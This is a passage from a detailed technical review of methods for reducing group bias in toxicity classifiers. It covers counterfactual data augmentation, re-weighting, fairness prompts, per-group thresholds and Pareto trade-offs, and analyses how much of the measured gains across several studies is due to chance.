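| | Settings | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Individual unfairness | All four |
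|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 24 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Group-class balance | 24 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| CDA | 24 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 24 | 2 |
| Dropout | 24 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Attention entropy | 24 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Causal-Debias | 24 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Few-shot examples | 18 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Fairness imagination | 18 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
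| Fairness instruction | 18 | 12 | 15 | 7 | 18 | 2 |

CDA lowered individual unfairness in all 24 of its settings, and the fairness instruction did so in all 18 of its settings. CDA's result is expected because the method trains the model on almost the same word swaps that the metric uses, but the instruction's result is more surprising. Wang and colleagues recommend the instruction as a baseline that other methods for prompted models should have to beat.

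By contrast, the group gaps shrank about as often as they would by chance. Across the six encoder methods and three kinds of gap, they shrank in 211 of 432 comparisons, or 49%. All four metrics improved together in 13 of the 144 encoder settings, compared with the 9 expected if each metric had an independent even chance of improving. The metrics are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that any of these methods reduces bias in general.

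Of the 13 successes, nine were for gender, four were for religion and none was for race. Race was also the hardest bias to reduce on the word-swap metric. On Civil Comments, the five encoder methods other than CDA lowered individual unfairness for race in only four of 20 settings. For religion on Jigsaw, the six encoder methods lowered individual unfairness in 23 of 24 settings but narrowed the FNR gap in only ten.

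The count treats a change of 0.01 points the same as a change of 30 points. For race on Jigsaw, attention entropy in RoBERTa narrowed the accuracy and FPR gaps and lowered individual unfairness, but it didn't count as improving every metric because the FNR gap rose from 6.54 to 6.55. The count also leaves out losses in accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the encoders kept or improved their accuracy in 49% of the settings on Civil Comments and 40% on Jigsaw, though the losses were usually small and never exceeded 3.8 points.

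### Where the plain model started

Some of the inconsistency has less to do with the methods than with the models they were compared against. The FNR gap for gender on Civil Comments shows this well:

| | Plain training | Range over the six methods | Methods that narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.98 | 3.50 to 10.67 | 6 |
| BERT, all bias types | 8.58 | 4.66 to 11.08 | 5 |
| RoBERTa, all bias types | 7.19 | 3.05 to 7.74 | 4 |
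| RoBERTa | 2.78 | 3.96 to 6.51 | 0 |

All six methods narrowed the gap in BERT and widened it in RoBERTa. Re-weighting, word swaps and dropout work in quite different ways, so it is unlikely that they are all good for one network and bad for the other. A simpler explanation is that plain BERT started with an unusually wide gap and plain RoBERTa with an unusually narrow one, and almost any change in training would have moved both gaps towards a more typical size.

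That would make dropout's success with gender much less impressive. Dropout reduced BERT's gender gap from 11.98 to 3.50, but it changed the gap by 1.2 points or less in the other three encoder versions, and in two of them the gap grew.

Similarly, for religion on Jigsaw, the RoBERTa trained only on religion began with an FNR gap of 47.47, far above the 21 to 31 of the other three versions, and all six methods reduced it. At the other extreme, plain BERT's FPR gap for gender on Civil Comments was 0.03, which left almost no room for improvement, and every method made it worse. Separating a method's effect from this kind of drift requires repeated training runs.

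### Fairer answers or fewer flags

The prompted models started with a different problem, low accuracy. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B labelled only 48% of the race comments on Jigsaw correctly. It did worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B on every bias type in both datasets. When most comments are harmless, a model that is wrong this often must be flagging many harmless ones.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It defines toxic language as language "likely to offend or harm others", whereas the labels usually count a comment as toxic only if at least half of the raters called it toxic. A model that applied the prompt's definition literally would flag many comments that offended only one rater in five.

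The fairness instruction raised accuracy in all 18 settings, which is odd for a sentence that says nothing about being accurate. The case of Llama on religion in the Jigsaw data suggests why:

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.17 | 25.67 | 31.87 | 8.33 | 4.28 |
| Few-shot examples | 86.83 | 7.67 | 4.83 | 23.17 | 2.00 |
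| Fairness imagination | 66.83 | 26.33 | 30.03 | 17.48 | 3.92 |
| Fairness instruction | 87.17 | 10.67 | 3.97 | 36.36 | 1.87 |

With the instruction, accuracy rose by 22 points and the FPR gap almost disappeared, but the FNR gap more than quadrupled. The model may simply have started to flag fewer comments about every religion, since a higher threshold would have the same effect. The small initial FNR gap fits this explanation, because a model that flags nearly everything misses hardly any abuse of any religion. An FNR gap of 36.36 means the miss rates for two of the three religions differed by at least 27 points.

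Wang and colleagues do not report the error rates for each group, but their totals suggest that the instruction reduced Llama's false positives. Out of 600 comments, Llama got 209 wrong with the plain prompt and 77 wrong with the instruction. If fewer than 132 of the comments (22%) were toxic, false positives must have fallen, even if Llama missed every toxic comment with the plain prompt. The share was probably below 22%, since only 8% of the whole collection is toxic.

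The results for the other two models fit as well. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same comments rose from 77% to 89%, its FPR gap fell from 17.40 to 3.13, and its FNR gap rose from 5.89 to 26.74. Qwen3-8B was still wrong about a third of the time after the instruction, presumably because it was still flagging too much. Its FNR gap stayed small, falling from 6.30 to 2.10, and this was one of the two settings in which the instruction improved all four metrics.

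For Llama, the few-shot examples had much the same effect as the instruction, although they don't mention fairness and are only labelled comments, one toxic and one harmless for each religion. Much of the instruction's effect on Llama may therefore have come from recalibrating the model, and perhaps any prompt that makes the model less likely to answer yes could produce it.

But fewer flags can't fully explain why the instruction reduced individual unfairness. Few-shot examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these comments from 57% to 77%, more than the instruction did, but individual unfairness rose from 5.52 to 5.99. The instruction lowered it to 3.60. In that model, at least, telling it not to rely on stereotypes seems to have weakened the influence of the group's name, which better accuracy alone did not do.

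The effects of the other prompts depended heavily on the model. Few-shot examples lowered individual unfairness in all six settings for Llama and raised it in all twelve for the Qwen models. Asking the model to imagine a world without bias lowered individual unfairness in all six settings for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, that prompt helped only for religion.

Small changes in prompt wording may matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama with few-shot examples classified only 28.55% of the gender comments in Civil Comments correctly. The final version reports 79.80%, while the scores for the plain prompt are the same in both. The later prompt template adds an instruction to analyse the comment that follows and answer only yes or no, which probably explains the difference.

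The version of Llama whose result was discarded did very well on some of the metrics. Its individual unfairness was 0.11 for race, 0.13 for gender and 0.33 for religion, the lowest for each bias type of any model tested on Civil Comments. Its FNR gap for gender was 0.19. It must have classified most harmless comments as toxic, whichever group they were about.

### The limits of the design

The models are small by current standards. The largest has eight billion parameters, and BERT and RoBERTa are the base versions. Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they found that predictions depended mostly on those steps rather than on the words of the comment. Leaving them out made sense for a study of explanations, but the results provide little evidence about the kind of model a platform might now use for difficult cases. A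 model that reasons about whether a remark attacks a group could respond quite differently to a fairness instruction.

The comparison also used its own implementations of the six encoder methods, so a poor score can reflect the implementation as much as the method itself. Causal-Debias ran without the outside sentences that its inventors had found important. Webster and colleagues had applied extra dropout during 100,000 further steps of general training. Here it was one of several changes to training on a few thousand comments, which is a much weaker test of whether dropout can reduce associations a model has already learned.

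Every method had to train on the same number of examples. This makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but it changes how CDA works, because CDA normally adds copies to the data. With the total fixed, the copies have to replace original comments, so the model sees less variety. This might be why CDA lowered accuracy in all 12 of its settings on Civil Comments, by up to 1.75 points.

None of the nine methods adjusts a classifier's threshold after training, which is the easiest way to trade false positives against false negatives. This omission also makes the scores harder to interpret. Because the models weren't set to flag the same share of comments, a reader can't tell whether the instruction made Llama fairer or only less likely to flag comments.

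The comparison uses English text and covers seven groups defined by race, gender and religion. It doesn't include gay or transgender people, although this line of research began largely with harmless sentences about gay people.

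## Whether measured gains repeat on new samples, datasets and biases

When a debiasing method narrows a fairness gap on Civil Comments but widens it on Jigsaw, the difference may be due to chance, since different test comments or another training run could have reversed it. The datasets may also differ in a way that affects how well the method works. Or the method may have a real side effect, such as missing more abuse, that shows up in only some metrics.

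Repeating an experiment with new comments or a new training run shows how much of a measured change is due to chance. Testing one unchanged classifier on two sets of comments shows how much the result depends on the test data. A real side effect of debiasing should appear each time.

### How far a score can move by chance

Suppose a test set has 200 comments about each of three religions, and 10% of them are toxic. Each group's false negative rate (FNR) then rests on 20 comments, and one more miss raises it by 5 points. The usual measure of sampling error is

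standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of comments).

If a classifier misses half of 20 toxic comments, the standard error of its miss rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. With another 20 comments, the same classifier could easily miss 40% or 60% of them.

The FNR gap combines the errors of all three groups, and it can't be negative because it adds up distances. A classifier that truly missed half of the abuse of each religion would still show an average gap of about 22 points on such a test.

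The Jigsaw test for religion that Wang and colleagues used was about this size. Their 28 encoder classifiers (four versions, each trained plainly and with each of six debiasing methods) had FNR gaps from 13 to 64 points, with an average of 33. Chance could account for much of that, but it explains the largest gaps less well because it should produce a gap above 50 points less than one time in 20. The two classifiers above 50, at 58 and 64, both used group-class balance on the comments for all three bias types, so that method may really have done harm.

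The 10% figure is an assumption, and the true share probably differs by religion. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) drew a test set from the same release, and 8% of its comments about Christians and 22% of its comments about Muslims were toxic. At those rates, 200 comments about Christians would include 16 toxic ones, and 200 about Muslims would include 44.

For race, the number of toxic comments in each group can be estimated from the scores. The encoders' gaps in false positive rate on Jigsaw are nearly all close to multiples of 0.32 points, which is the effect of one comment in about 315. Each group had 400 comments, so if about 315 were non-toxic, about 85 must have been toxic. If a classifier missed half of the toxic comments in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap in false negative rate of about 6 points. The 28 encoders averaged 6.6. Their results are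 not independent, because they were all tested on the same comments, but the scores give little reason to believe that the encoders missed more abuse of one race than of the other.

The larger Civil Comments test is more reliable. With 1,000 comments per religion, about 100 of them toxic, chance would produce an average FNR gap of 10 points. All 28 encoders had gaps of 22 points or more, so the difference between religions there is real.

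Comparing two classifiers on the same comments removes some of the noise, because both are tested on the same hard cases, but it doesn't remove all of it. If retraining changes four of 20 decisions, and each change is equally likely to add or remove a miss, the group's number of misses will typically change by two, which moves its miss rate by 10 percentage points.

### From validation data to test data

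A developer would normally try several methods, pick the classifier that is fairest on a validation set and expect it to stay the fairest on new comments. Wang and colleagues tested this expectation by ranking their plain and debiased classifiers by fairness on validation comments and comparing that ranking with the one on the test set. For Civil Comments, they drew 500 validation comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion, and repeated the draw six times for the encoders and three times for the prompted models.

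The validation ranking predicted the test ranking for group gaps no better than chance, according to a footnote in the paper. It predicted the test ranking well for individual unfairness, which is the change in score when identity words are swapped. With prompted models, the two rankings agreed perfectly.

The disagreement between the validation and test rankings is the most direct evidence that noise is a large part of the problem. Both sets of comments came from the same dataset, so a difference between datasets can't explain it. A strong side effect of some method would have appeared in both sets and made the rankings agree. Either the gaps were too noisy at this sample size, or the methods' true effects on them were too small to detect.

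Results for individual unfairness repeat better because every comment, toxic or not, contributes to the metric. The metric also compares each comment with a copy of itself, so it depends less on which comments are in the sample.

### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning uses random numbers to order the training comments and set the starting weights of the network's last layer. A "seed" determines these numbers. Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but can treat less common kinds of comment differently.

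In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained 14 language models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to DeBERTa-large with 400 million, on Jigsaw and on the smaller HateXplain dataset of social media posts. They compared, for example, texts that mention any religion with texts that mention none. They measured unfairness as the larger of two differences between these groups, one in the false positive rate and one in the share of toxic texts caught.

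On Jigsaw, changing only the seed moved this measure by up to 5 points. On HateXplain, it moved the measure for religion by 15 points or more in several models. DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80% across seeds, but its unfairness ranged from 11 to 30 points, which placed it among the best or the worst models in the study depending on the seed.

The choice of model mattered about as much. Unfairness differed by 10 points between the best and worst of the 14 models on Jigsaw and by 15 on HateXplain. Larger models were slightly fairer on average, but size explained only about 13% of the variation on Jigsaw and 4% on HateXplain.

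Baldini and colleagues used the same test texts for every seed, so this variation comes on top of sampling error. They also used much broader groups than single religions. A comparison of Christians with Muslims would use far fewer comments and would probably vary more.

Wang and colleagues give no measure of spread for their nine-method comparison, but they give two sets of scores for plain BERT on race in Civil Comments. In the main table, its FPR gap is 0.50 and its individual unfairness is 3.17. In a later table that averages three runs, they are 1.04 and 3.64. Attention entropy counts as an improvement in the main table because it lowered individual unfairness from 3.17 to 2.95. That drop of 0.22 is less than half the 0.47 difference between plain BERT's two individual unfairness scores.

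### The same classifier on two tests

The result sometimes depends on the test set. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments and tested each classifier twice, once on the original comments and once with the identity words swapped so that every group appeared in the same sentences. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments caught, in percentage points, on the original test and then on the swapped one.

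| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 8.1 → 3.8 | 4.4 → 0.2 | 6.0 → 10.8 |
| BERT | 11.1 → 3.6 | 1.7 → 0.2 | 2.7 → 6.2 |
| RoBERTa | 8.4 → 3.1 | 12.7 → 1.1 | 3.0 → 16.0 |

Both tests used the same trained models. On the original comments, RoBERTa looks quite fair on religion and unfair on race, but on the swapped comments it looks unfair on religion and quite fair on race. For each attribute, the scores of all three models change in the same direction, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

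Only the identity words can cause a gap on the swapped comments. For religion, the rest of the text in the original comments seems to have partly cancelled the effect of those words.

This helps explain why Elsafoury and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about word swaps than Wang and colleagues did. Elsafoury's team compared several sources of bias, including the stereotypes a model learns before fine-tuning and the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments. They also examined what they call "overamplification bias", which arises when some groups appear in more comments, and so in more contexts, than others. To remove overamplification bias, they trained on comments with swapped identity words, a form of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

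The swapped training data worked best. For gender and religion, it narrowed nearly every gap in all three models and widened none. In RoBERTa, the religion gap in abuse caught fell from 16.0 points to 0.3. For race, it narrowed every gap only in ALBERT. The race gap in abuse caught widened from 0.2 to 1.9 points in BERT and from 1.1 to 3.8 in RoBERTa.

But these gains come from the swapped test, which uses the same kind of rewriting that the classifiers had trained on. The results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that CDA always lowers individual unfairness, but they don't show that it narrows gaps on real comments. Changing the seed can also move a result on Jigsaw by 5 points, which is more than the setbacks for race, so those setbacks may not reflect a real difference between race and the other attributes.

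Removing stereotypes from the models before fine-tuning mostly failed to narrow the gaps. Adding artificial toxic comments to equalise each group's share of toxic comments had mixed results. In BERT, it narrowed the religion gap in abuse caught from 6.3 to 4.9 points but widened the gap in false positive rates from 0.8 to 2.0. The classifiers also became worse at ranking comments overall.

Elsafoury and colleagues also tried to rank the sources of bias by how strongly each one correlated with the gaps across gender, race and religion. In ALBERT and RoBERTa, some correlations were above 0.98, while in BERT the correlations with the FPR gap were about zero. With only three attributes, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. None did, so the swap experiment is better evidence than the ranking.

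### Narrower gaps through more missed abuse

Delaney and colleagues built a toolkit for making classifiers fairer and compared it with five existing methods applied to BERT. They report that all five reduced bias on Twitter data but not on Jigsaw, which suggests that gains on one dataset may not repeat on another.

The metric is the gap between groups in the share of toxic texts caught. The Twitter results cover gender in Polish tweets, and the Jigsaw results in the main text cover religion. An appendix adds race, comparing comments about Black people with comments about Asian people. "Rebalancing" repeats or drops texts so that each group has the same number, and the two penalties are extra terms in the training loss.

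| | Polish tweets, gender | Jigsaw, religion | Jigsaw, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 21.4 | 7.3 | 23.7 |
| CDA | 16.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Dropout | 13.8 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| Rebalancing | 19.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Penalty on unequal flagging | 17.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Penalty on unequal detection | 13.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

All five methods narrowed the gap for race. Those comments also come from Jigsaw, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation. CDA, dropout and rebalancing widened the gap for religion, but by no more than 2.4 points. The smallest religious group had only 78 toxic test comments, so each comment accounts for 1.3 points, and these three failures could easily be due to chance.

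The successes are more interesting. The published gaps, accuracies and group sizes make it possible to work out how many toxic texts each classifier caught:

| | Polish tweets, one gender (of 172) | Polish tweets, other gender (of 13) | About Black people (of 364) | About Asian people (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 50 | 1 | 232 | 10 |
| CDA | 54 | 2 | 188 | 11 |
| Dropout | 37 | 1 | 221 | 12 |
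| Rebalancing | 46 | 1 | 195 | 12 |
| Penalty on unequal flagging | 44 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Penalty on unequal detection | 36 | 1 | 168 | 13 |

On the Polish tweets, four of the five methods caught no more abuse in the smaller group than plain BERT did, and narrowed the gap only by missing more abuse in the larger group. CDA caught more abuse in both groups, but only one more tweet in the smaller group. The plain classifier had little chance to learn to detect abuse in that group because its training data contained only 18 toxic tweets from it.

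The pattern for race is similar. CDA cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.7 by missing 44 more toxic comments about Black people and catching one more about Asian people. Overall accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged far fewer harmless comments. That may be a good trade for some websites, but a reader who saw only the gap would think the method had improved detection of abuse against Asian people.

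The gains in the smaller groups are one to three texts each, too few to count as evidence. The 44 extra misses are much harder to attribute to sampling and appear to be a real side effect, though a second training run might change the number. Delaney and colleagues warn that such small numbers of toxic texts make their estimates unstable.

### Swear words, identity words and dialect

In a 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues (not the Causal-Debias team) trained each classifier three times, which makes it possible to distinguish some effects from random variation between training runs. They used RoBERTa-large and 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic.

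They tried two kinds of automatic debiasing. One trains RoBERTa together with a simple model that sees only the suspect features, such as the number of swear words in a tweet. The simple model already accounts for whatever those features predict, so training pushes RoBERTa to learn more from the rest of the text. They then discard the simple model. The other kind trains on a selected third of the tweets, such as those that are hard for a network to classify, on the theory that the easy ones contain misleading shortcuts.

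The table gives the FPR on tweets with three kinds of words, in percent. Where the three runs differed, the standard deviation follows.

| | Accuracy | Identity words | Slurs and reclaimed terms | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.2 | 10.2 ± 1.3 | 85.7 | 64.7 ± 0.8 |
| Simple model of swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 ± 1.5 | 85.7 | 43.7 ± 3.1 |
| Simple model of all listed words | 90.4 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 71.4 | 44.6 ± 1.5 |
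| Random third of the tweets | 94.1 | 9.3 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 0.6 |
| Hard third | 94.5 | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 85.7 | 62.0 ± 1.1 |
| Easy third | 94.0 | 5.9 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 60.3 ± 3.8 |

Training with the simple model of swear words cut false positives on swearing by 21 points, several times the variation between runs. It also lowered accuracy by more than 4 points and raised false positives on identity words from 10.2% to 14.0%. That rise looks like a real side effect of reducing the bias against swearing. Perhaps RoBERTa relied more on words such as "gay" or "Muslim" once it could no longer use swear words as evidence.

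The improvement on slurs, from 85.7% to 71.4%, is much weaker evidence. Those percentages fit a group of only 14 harmless tweets, of which the classifier wrongly flagged 12 before and 10 after. Low variation between runs doesn't show that the improvement would repeat on other tweets, because all the runs used the same 14.

Training on either the hard or the easy third of the data reduced false positives on identity words, even though the link between these words and toxic labels was weaker than usual in the hard third and stronger than usual in the easy third. How far a method cleans up the data evidently does not reliably predict what the classifier will do.

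Zhou and colleagues also tried the simple-model method on a second Twitter dataset. The false positive rate rose from 63.6% to 72.7% for swear words and from 25.0% to 28.6% for identity words. These figures fit a change of one tweet in each group, from 7 to 8 of 11 and from 7 to 8 of 28, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the method works on other datasets.

Their results on dialect are a better test. On the original dataset, training on the hard third reduced the false positive rate for tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 13.7%, with little variation between runs. The team then ran the classifiers on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had reported their race. The plain classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Training on the hard third left that difference almost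 unchanged, at 5.3 points.

This experiment changed both the tweets and the definition of the group. Many Black authors don't tweet in African American English, so a method could reduce dialect bias and still treat Black and white authors differently for other reasons. The new tweets also had no toxicity labels, and the comparison assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

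Correcting the labels did better on both tests. The team used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white authors. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to non-toxic. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. The FPR for the dialect fell to 12.7%, and the difference between authors fell to 3.7 points.

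The second of those figures may rest on few tweets. About 9% of the people who supplied the data were African American. If they wrote 9% of the 12,000 tweets, the drop in the share of their tweets flagged, from 12.6% to 10.6%, is about 22 tweets. The team also warned against using the method in practice, since GPT-3 had probably been trained on little African American English and can itself produce toxic text.

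### Reducing one bias and increasing another

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked systematically for side effects of bias mitigation. Their experiments covered stereotypes in general-purpose language models, not toxicity classifiers.

One study tested four techniques for reducing bias about gender, race, religion or profession, targeting one kind at a time in ten models with one to seven billion parameters. One technique adds an instruction to the prompt to avoid stereotypes, one edits some of the model's weights, and two subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal values as it runs. The study measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 attempts.

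The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations: one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that has nothing to do with it. A good model should prefer a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and should choose the stereotyped one half the time. The overall score combines the two:

score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

C is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72.

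Only 20.6% of the attempts significantly improved the score for the bias they targeted. Scores for the other biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. If the techniques had no effect, significant harm should appear in only a few percent of cases, so noise can't explain this result. Differences between datasets can't explain it either, because the sentences were the same before and after debiasing.

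It is less clear that one bias was exchanged for another, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. If C drops from 90 to 85 and S stays at 60, the score drops from 72 to 68 although the model is no more stereotyped. Seven of the ten models lost coherence on average. Attempts to reduce bias about professions lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points, which suggests general damage to the models. Chand and colleagues favour the explanation that models store ideas about race, religion and gender in overlapping form, so changing one disturbs the others. Their plot of stereotype scores, which leaves out coherence, shows that many attempts reduced the targeted stereotypes and increased others, but it doesn't show why.

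Attempts aimed at other biases produced both their largest improvements and their largest setbacks on religion. Religion had only 78 test items, compared with 976 for race, so part of that pattern is probably noise. The prompt instruction reduced the targeted stereotypes in only 45% of attempts. It worked much less reliably than the fairness instruction did against individual unfairness in toxicity classification, but choosing between continuations is a different task.

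The best-supported side effect in Wang and colleagues' comparison of toxicity classifiers is a trade-off between metrics for the same bias, rather than between biases. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) lowered BERT's individual unfairness for race on Civil Comments but widened its gaps in false positive and false negative rates. If a third of the comments were toxic, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 1.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. Both gaps would then be more than four times their standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

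## Combining methods and choosing among trade-offs

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) makes a classifier less sensitive to identity words but can widen the gaps between groups, and re-weighting can do the opposite. Combining the two worked fairly well when Chen and colleagues tried it on gender bias. Other researchers have tested other combinations, but where these fall short, a site's operators have to decide which errors they most want to avoid.

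### Combining two or three methods

Wang and colleagues paired three ways of changing the training data with the "input × gradient" version of a penalty on identity words. The table gives individual unfairness in percentage points.

| | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | | | |
| Original data | – | 1.47 | 2.76 |
| Group balance | 4.50 | 0.01 | 2.16 |
| Group-class balance | 3.05 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
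| CDA | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| **Gender** | | | |
| Original data | – | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Group balance | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Group-class balance | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CDA | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Every combination did better than either of its methods alone, and with the L1 penalty, swapping the identity words hardly changed the scores. But Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report no other metric for the combinations. Without accuracy figures, a reader can't rule out that some of these classifiers gave nearly every comment the same score. Even if the classifiers stayed accurate, they could have wide gaps between groups, as BERT did in false negative rates (FNR) for race with CDA alone.

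Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured more. They trained small neural networks on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, and combined three methods. One was gender swapping, a form of CDA. Another used word vectors from which earlier researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The third trained the network on 60,000 less skewed tweets first. They tested the results on 1,152 template sentences, identical for women and men except for the gender words. These are the results for one network, with the gaps in percentage points:

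| | FPR gap | FNR gap | AUC, templates | AUC, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Gender swapping | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Swapping + debiased vectors | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Swapping + extra tweets | 9.5 | 14.1 | 0.768 | 0.862 |
| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in both gaps. Adding the debiased vectors brought them close to zero, and Park and colleagues call this their most effective combination. But its AUC on the templates was 0.667. If the scores follow bell curves, a classifier with that AUC would misclassify about 38% of the sentences, for women and men alike. Using all three methods left wider gaps, but the error rate under the same assumption would be about 23%.

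Methods can also interfere with each other. Adding the extra tweets to gender swapping more than doubled both gaps in this network, but in the two other networks that Park and colleagues tested, combining all three methods gave the smallest gaps. Like other template tests, this one doesn't measure the gaps on real comments.

The order of the steps matters too. Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a developer who applies CDA and then replaces every gendered word with a placeholder. "She is a doctor" and its copy "He is a doctor" become the same sentence, so the only lasting effect is that comments with gendered words count twice in training. Fillies and colleagues suggest combining methods that act on different things, such as word swaps and re-weighting, but they base this on a literature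 review and ran no experiments.

### Four communities at once

In *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) set a stricter goal of reducing bias without making the classifier worse for any community. They compared tweets that another model had labelled as African American, Hispanic, Asian or white English.

Their method starts with the harmless tweets in validation data that a trained classifier flags as toxic, whichever community they come from. A program finds the word that contributes most to the prediction of a second classifier (the "007" of the title), replaces it with a random word, and repeats this until the prediction changes. The developer then adds the altered tweets to the training data as non-toxic examples and retrains the original classifier.

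The measure of bias was the average false positive rate (FPR) of the communities with high rates minus that of the others. A run counted as a success if this gap shrank by at least 4%, no average FPR rose, and no average F1 score fell by more than 5%. With five models, three datasets and four versions of the second classifier, 48 of 60 runs succeeded. Older methods succeeded in only one of 23 runs on the simplest model.

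The successes were small, however, with the gap shrinking by an average of 8.2% of its original size. For the simplest model, on its most biased dataset, the gap fell from 19 percentage points to between 16 and 17.

Shrestha and Srinivasan report FPR and F1 but not FNR. The omission matters because adding non-toxic examples should make a classifier flag fewer tweets. On the largest dataset, the simplest model's false positives fell by 10% or more, but its F1 scores fell slightly. Fewer false positives would normally raise F1, so the model almost certainly missed more toxic tweets. The conclusion that no community is worse off therefore holds only for the metrics they checked.

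### Pareto frontiers

If no option is best on every measure, a developer can still discard any option that is worse than another on some measure and better on none. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, where choosing an option that does better on one measure means accepting a worse result on another.

Wang and colleagues trained seven versions of BERT on Civil Comments about race. If only the FPR and FNR gaps count, three are on the frontier: group balance (0.25 and 10.46), plain training (0.50 and 10.04) and Causal-Debias (3.90 and 7.98). Plain training beats the other four on both gaps. If the accuracy gap and individual unfairness also count, every version except dropout is on the frontier. A frontier therefore narrows the choice less as a developer considers more metrics. Some of these positions also depend on differences small enough to be chance.

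Seven methods give seven points. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, traced a continuous frontier between overall accuracy and the accuracy gap, developing an approach from Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*. They trained with a loss of this form:

loss = α × prediction loss + (1 − α) × (loss on group A − loss on group B)²

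α ranges from 0, where only equality between the groups counts, to 1, where only accuracy does. Normally a developer has to retrain the classifier for each value of α. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, that produces the classifier's final-layer weights for whatever α the user picks.

They tested this on tweets in two dialects and on Civil Comments about women and men. Plain BERT's accuracy was 88.8% on the tweets, with a gap of 5.9 points between dialects, and 84.7% on Civil Comments, with a gap of 3.9 points. Lowering α narrowed the gap but modestly reduced accuracy. At the same overall accuracy, their loss narrowed the gap by 0.9 points more on the tweets and 1.5 points more on Civil Comments than a loss meant to equalise FNR. A method evidently does better on a metric when it optimises that metric directly.

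This metric may not be worth optimising. Annotators labelled 96% of the tweets in African American English toxic, compared with 75% of the others. A classifier that flagged every harmless tweet in African American English would lose only four points of accuracy on that dialect, so the frontier could hide false positives, the error that worries people most. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of biased labels but do not report FPR or FNR gaps.

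### Setting a limit with OxonFair

OxonFair, the toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, takes a trained classifier and gives each group its own threshold. The user chooses a constraint, such as a gap between groups of at most 5 percentage points in the share of toxic comments caught, and a metric to maximise, such as accuracy.

The program sorts each group's validation comments by score and keeps running totals down the list to count how many toxic and harmless comments each possible threshold would flag. It then tries every combination of the groups' thresholds. With 100 thresholds per group, there are 10,000 combinations for two groups and a million for three. The program picks the option on the resulting frontier that maximises the objective within the constraint. It has to use validation data because a network that has memorised its training data shows almost no gaps on that data.

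OxonFair achieves the effect of separate thresholds for each group without requiring a group label for each comment it classifies. It trains the network to estimate the group as well as toxicity, then shifts the toxicity score according to that estimate. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal values, so the program can merge them into one. The finished classifier has a single score and a single threshold, like an ordinary classifier.

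Delaney and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw comments about Christians, Muslims and other religions, with the 5-point constraint and three different objectives. Their published accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 imply roughly these counts per 1,000 comments:

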